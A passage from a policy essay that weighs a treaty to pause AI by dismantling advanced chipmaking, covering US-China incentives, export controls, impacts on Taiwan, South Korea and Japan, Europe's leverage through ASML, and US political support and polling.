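America's lead in chips may not last, however. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China expects to need ten years to catch up. If the lead is going to shrink, the United States has a reason to trade it for a treaty while it is still large. This argument will not persuade American officials who expect superintelligence within a few years and think they can control it, because they would hope to win before China caught up.

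Destruction would appeal to China because it could erase the American lead. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither country will accept a subordinate position in AI. Equal chip stocks close to zero would meet that condition better than a monitoring treaty that preserved the current ratio of American to Chinese chips.

China also has reasons for alarm. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, China's strategy is to follow closely behind American models while it catches up in chips, and to lead in applying AI, especially in manufacturing. That would require many chips. A treaty that closed SMIC's advanced lines would destroy an industry that China built because the United States had cut off its supply. If the treaty later collapsed, the countries where former ASML, Zeiss and TSMC engineers lived could probably rebuild first. Chinese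 leaders might see the treaty as a way to make China's disadvantage permanent. They would have less to fear from an EUV-only ban, which would spare SMIC.

### Do export controls help to get a deal?

Supporters of American controls on chip exports argue that China will agree to a pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so a country should give up its advantage only as part of a treaty. They also argue that the controls, which date from 2022, have already done their diplomatic damage, and that relaxing them would give away leverage without restoring much trust.

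alesziegler thinks that the controls do more harm than good. Governments usually reserve such measures for outcasts, and if China receives that treatment anyway, it has less reason to behave well. American leaders also imposed the controls to stay ahead, with no plan to trade them for a pause.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether the controls give as much leverage as they seem to. Smugglers get around them, better algorithms make up for missing hardware, and countries can gain a lot by spreading smaller models through their economies. American policy has also been erratic, which makes the controls hard to bargain with because the next official may lift them for nothing in return. President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's main rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with a 25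 percent tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter controls.

The leverage argument is reasonable when applied to China. But if Krueger is right that the United States is harder to persuade, controls that widen the American lead also increase what Americans would have to give up.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan would suffer the largest loss for its size. TSMC's $0.9 trillion portion of the cost comes to about $39,000 for each of Taiwan's 23 million people, although foreign investors own most of the company's shares. Many Taiwanese also regard TSMC as a "silicon shield", because its chips give the United States and others a strong economic reason to prevent a Chinese invasion. Closing the best fabs would weaken that reason, and money could not replace the lost protection. Taiwan would probably want a firmer American promise to protect it, which China would oppose in the same negotiations.

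China also objects to Taiwan signing treaties as a state. But the IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971. Chip inspectors could use a similar arrangement.

South Korea dominates the world market for memory chips, as CER's *It's up to the EU to hold back the great tech decoupling* notes, and semiconductors made up almost a quarter of its exports in 2025. The country would do best under a treaty that scrapped only the lines that stack memory for AI chips, since SK Hynix and Samsung could keep selling ordinary memory. But they would earn much less from it, because the demand from AI companies that raised some DRAM prices by more than 600 percent in 2025 would vanish.

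Japan would lose less, because many of its companies' products would still have buyers in DUV fabs. According to CER, these companies have near-monopolies in some chipmaking chemicals and specialised equipment. Japan would have to abandon Rapidus, a company set up to make 2 nm chips in Japan, in which the government has invested more than ¥1 trillion. Under a DUV ban, Japan would lose most of the industry.

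### Could Europe force a pause through ASML?

Some writers think Europe could act without waiting for the United States and China. AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race* summarises an article arguing that an EU ban on exports of ASML's machines could force a pause. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, a LessWrong post, proposes also stopping exports of Zeiss optics. It predicts that existing machines would keep running for a while, but that production would eventually stop for lack of parts and maintenance.

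Europe would lose less AI than the United States. It has only 4.8 percent of the world's GPU-cluster performance, according to Dubach in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, and Casteels reports that European customers accounted for less than 1 percent of ASML's €32 billion revenue in 2025. But a complete ban would ruin ASML, Europe's most valuable company, because nearly all of its income comes from exports.

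An export ban would also act slowly. ASML's deliveries in 2026 will increase the number of EUV machines in use by about a fifth. Stopping those deliveries would prevent that growth but leave about 370 machines printing chips, so withdrawing maintenance would matter much more than refusing new orders.

Casteels doubts that Europe could use this power. Each EU country decides its own export controls, so the decision would be up to the Netherlands, which has restricted ASML only under American pressure. ASML also develops and builds its light sources in San Diego. The United States claims control over foreign products that contain American technology, and it could cut off the supply of light sources if the Dutch defied it.

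The Netherlands and the EU are currently resisting American pressure to restrict the chip trade. The MATCH Act, a bill that American senators introduced in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of advanced machines for Chinese chipmakers. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States imposed its own. Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that the EU has also told Washington not to impose its chip restrictions on Europe. A government fighting to keep ASML's Chinese customers seems unlikely to give up all of the company's customers.

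European writers who want to use ASML's machines as leverage disagree about the purpose. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant that only organisations that develop AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy the most advanced machines. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven, in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (2026), shares their concerns but thinks only international agreements can work. Boekestijn, in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (2026), would use the same threat to obtain more AI, by withholding the machines from the United States until Europeans got access to its best AI models.

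### Support in the United States

Plan A gives its own proposal a 3 to 15 percent chance. Dismantling requires larger sacrifices from the same two governments and from several others, so its chance is presumably lower.

American politicians have begun to propose pauses, but the best-known measures would not scrap hardware. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would leave existing chips and fabs alone. Puel's *Bernie Sanders : « Nous devons mettre l’IA en pause. IMMÉDIATEMENT »* (2026) reports that he demanded an immediate pause in September 2026. That month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development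 of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. Congress has not passed it.

Opponents of the moratorium mostly argue that it would help China. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald predicts that companies would keep building elsewhere, and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* says that China is not slowing down. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, partly agrees. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a ban limited to American data centres because it would weaken the United States and leave dangerous AI possible elsewhere, and calls instead for a prohibition on superintelligence. These objections are much weaker against a treaty that also binds China.

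In a newspaper opinion piece summarised in AllMind's *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, Krueger urged governments to negotiate an agreement in 2026, stop production of advanced AI chips and ban or restrict new data centres. He named TSMC and ASML as the critical companies. The piece evidently ran in USA Today in January, since *A Radical Proposal* (2026) describes one there by an AI professor with the same argument. As summarised, it called for an end to production, which is milder than his April proposal to remove existing chips and fabs.

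Polls suggest that many Americans would welcome a slowdown in principle. In a Pew survey published in September 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. A poll of 2,000 adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe. Neither poll measured whether people would accept more expensive phones or a smaller pension in exchange for a slowdown.
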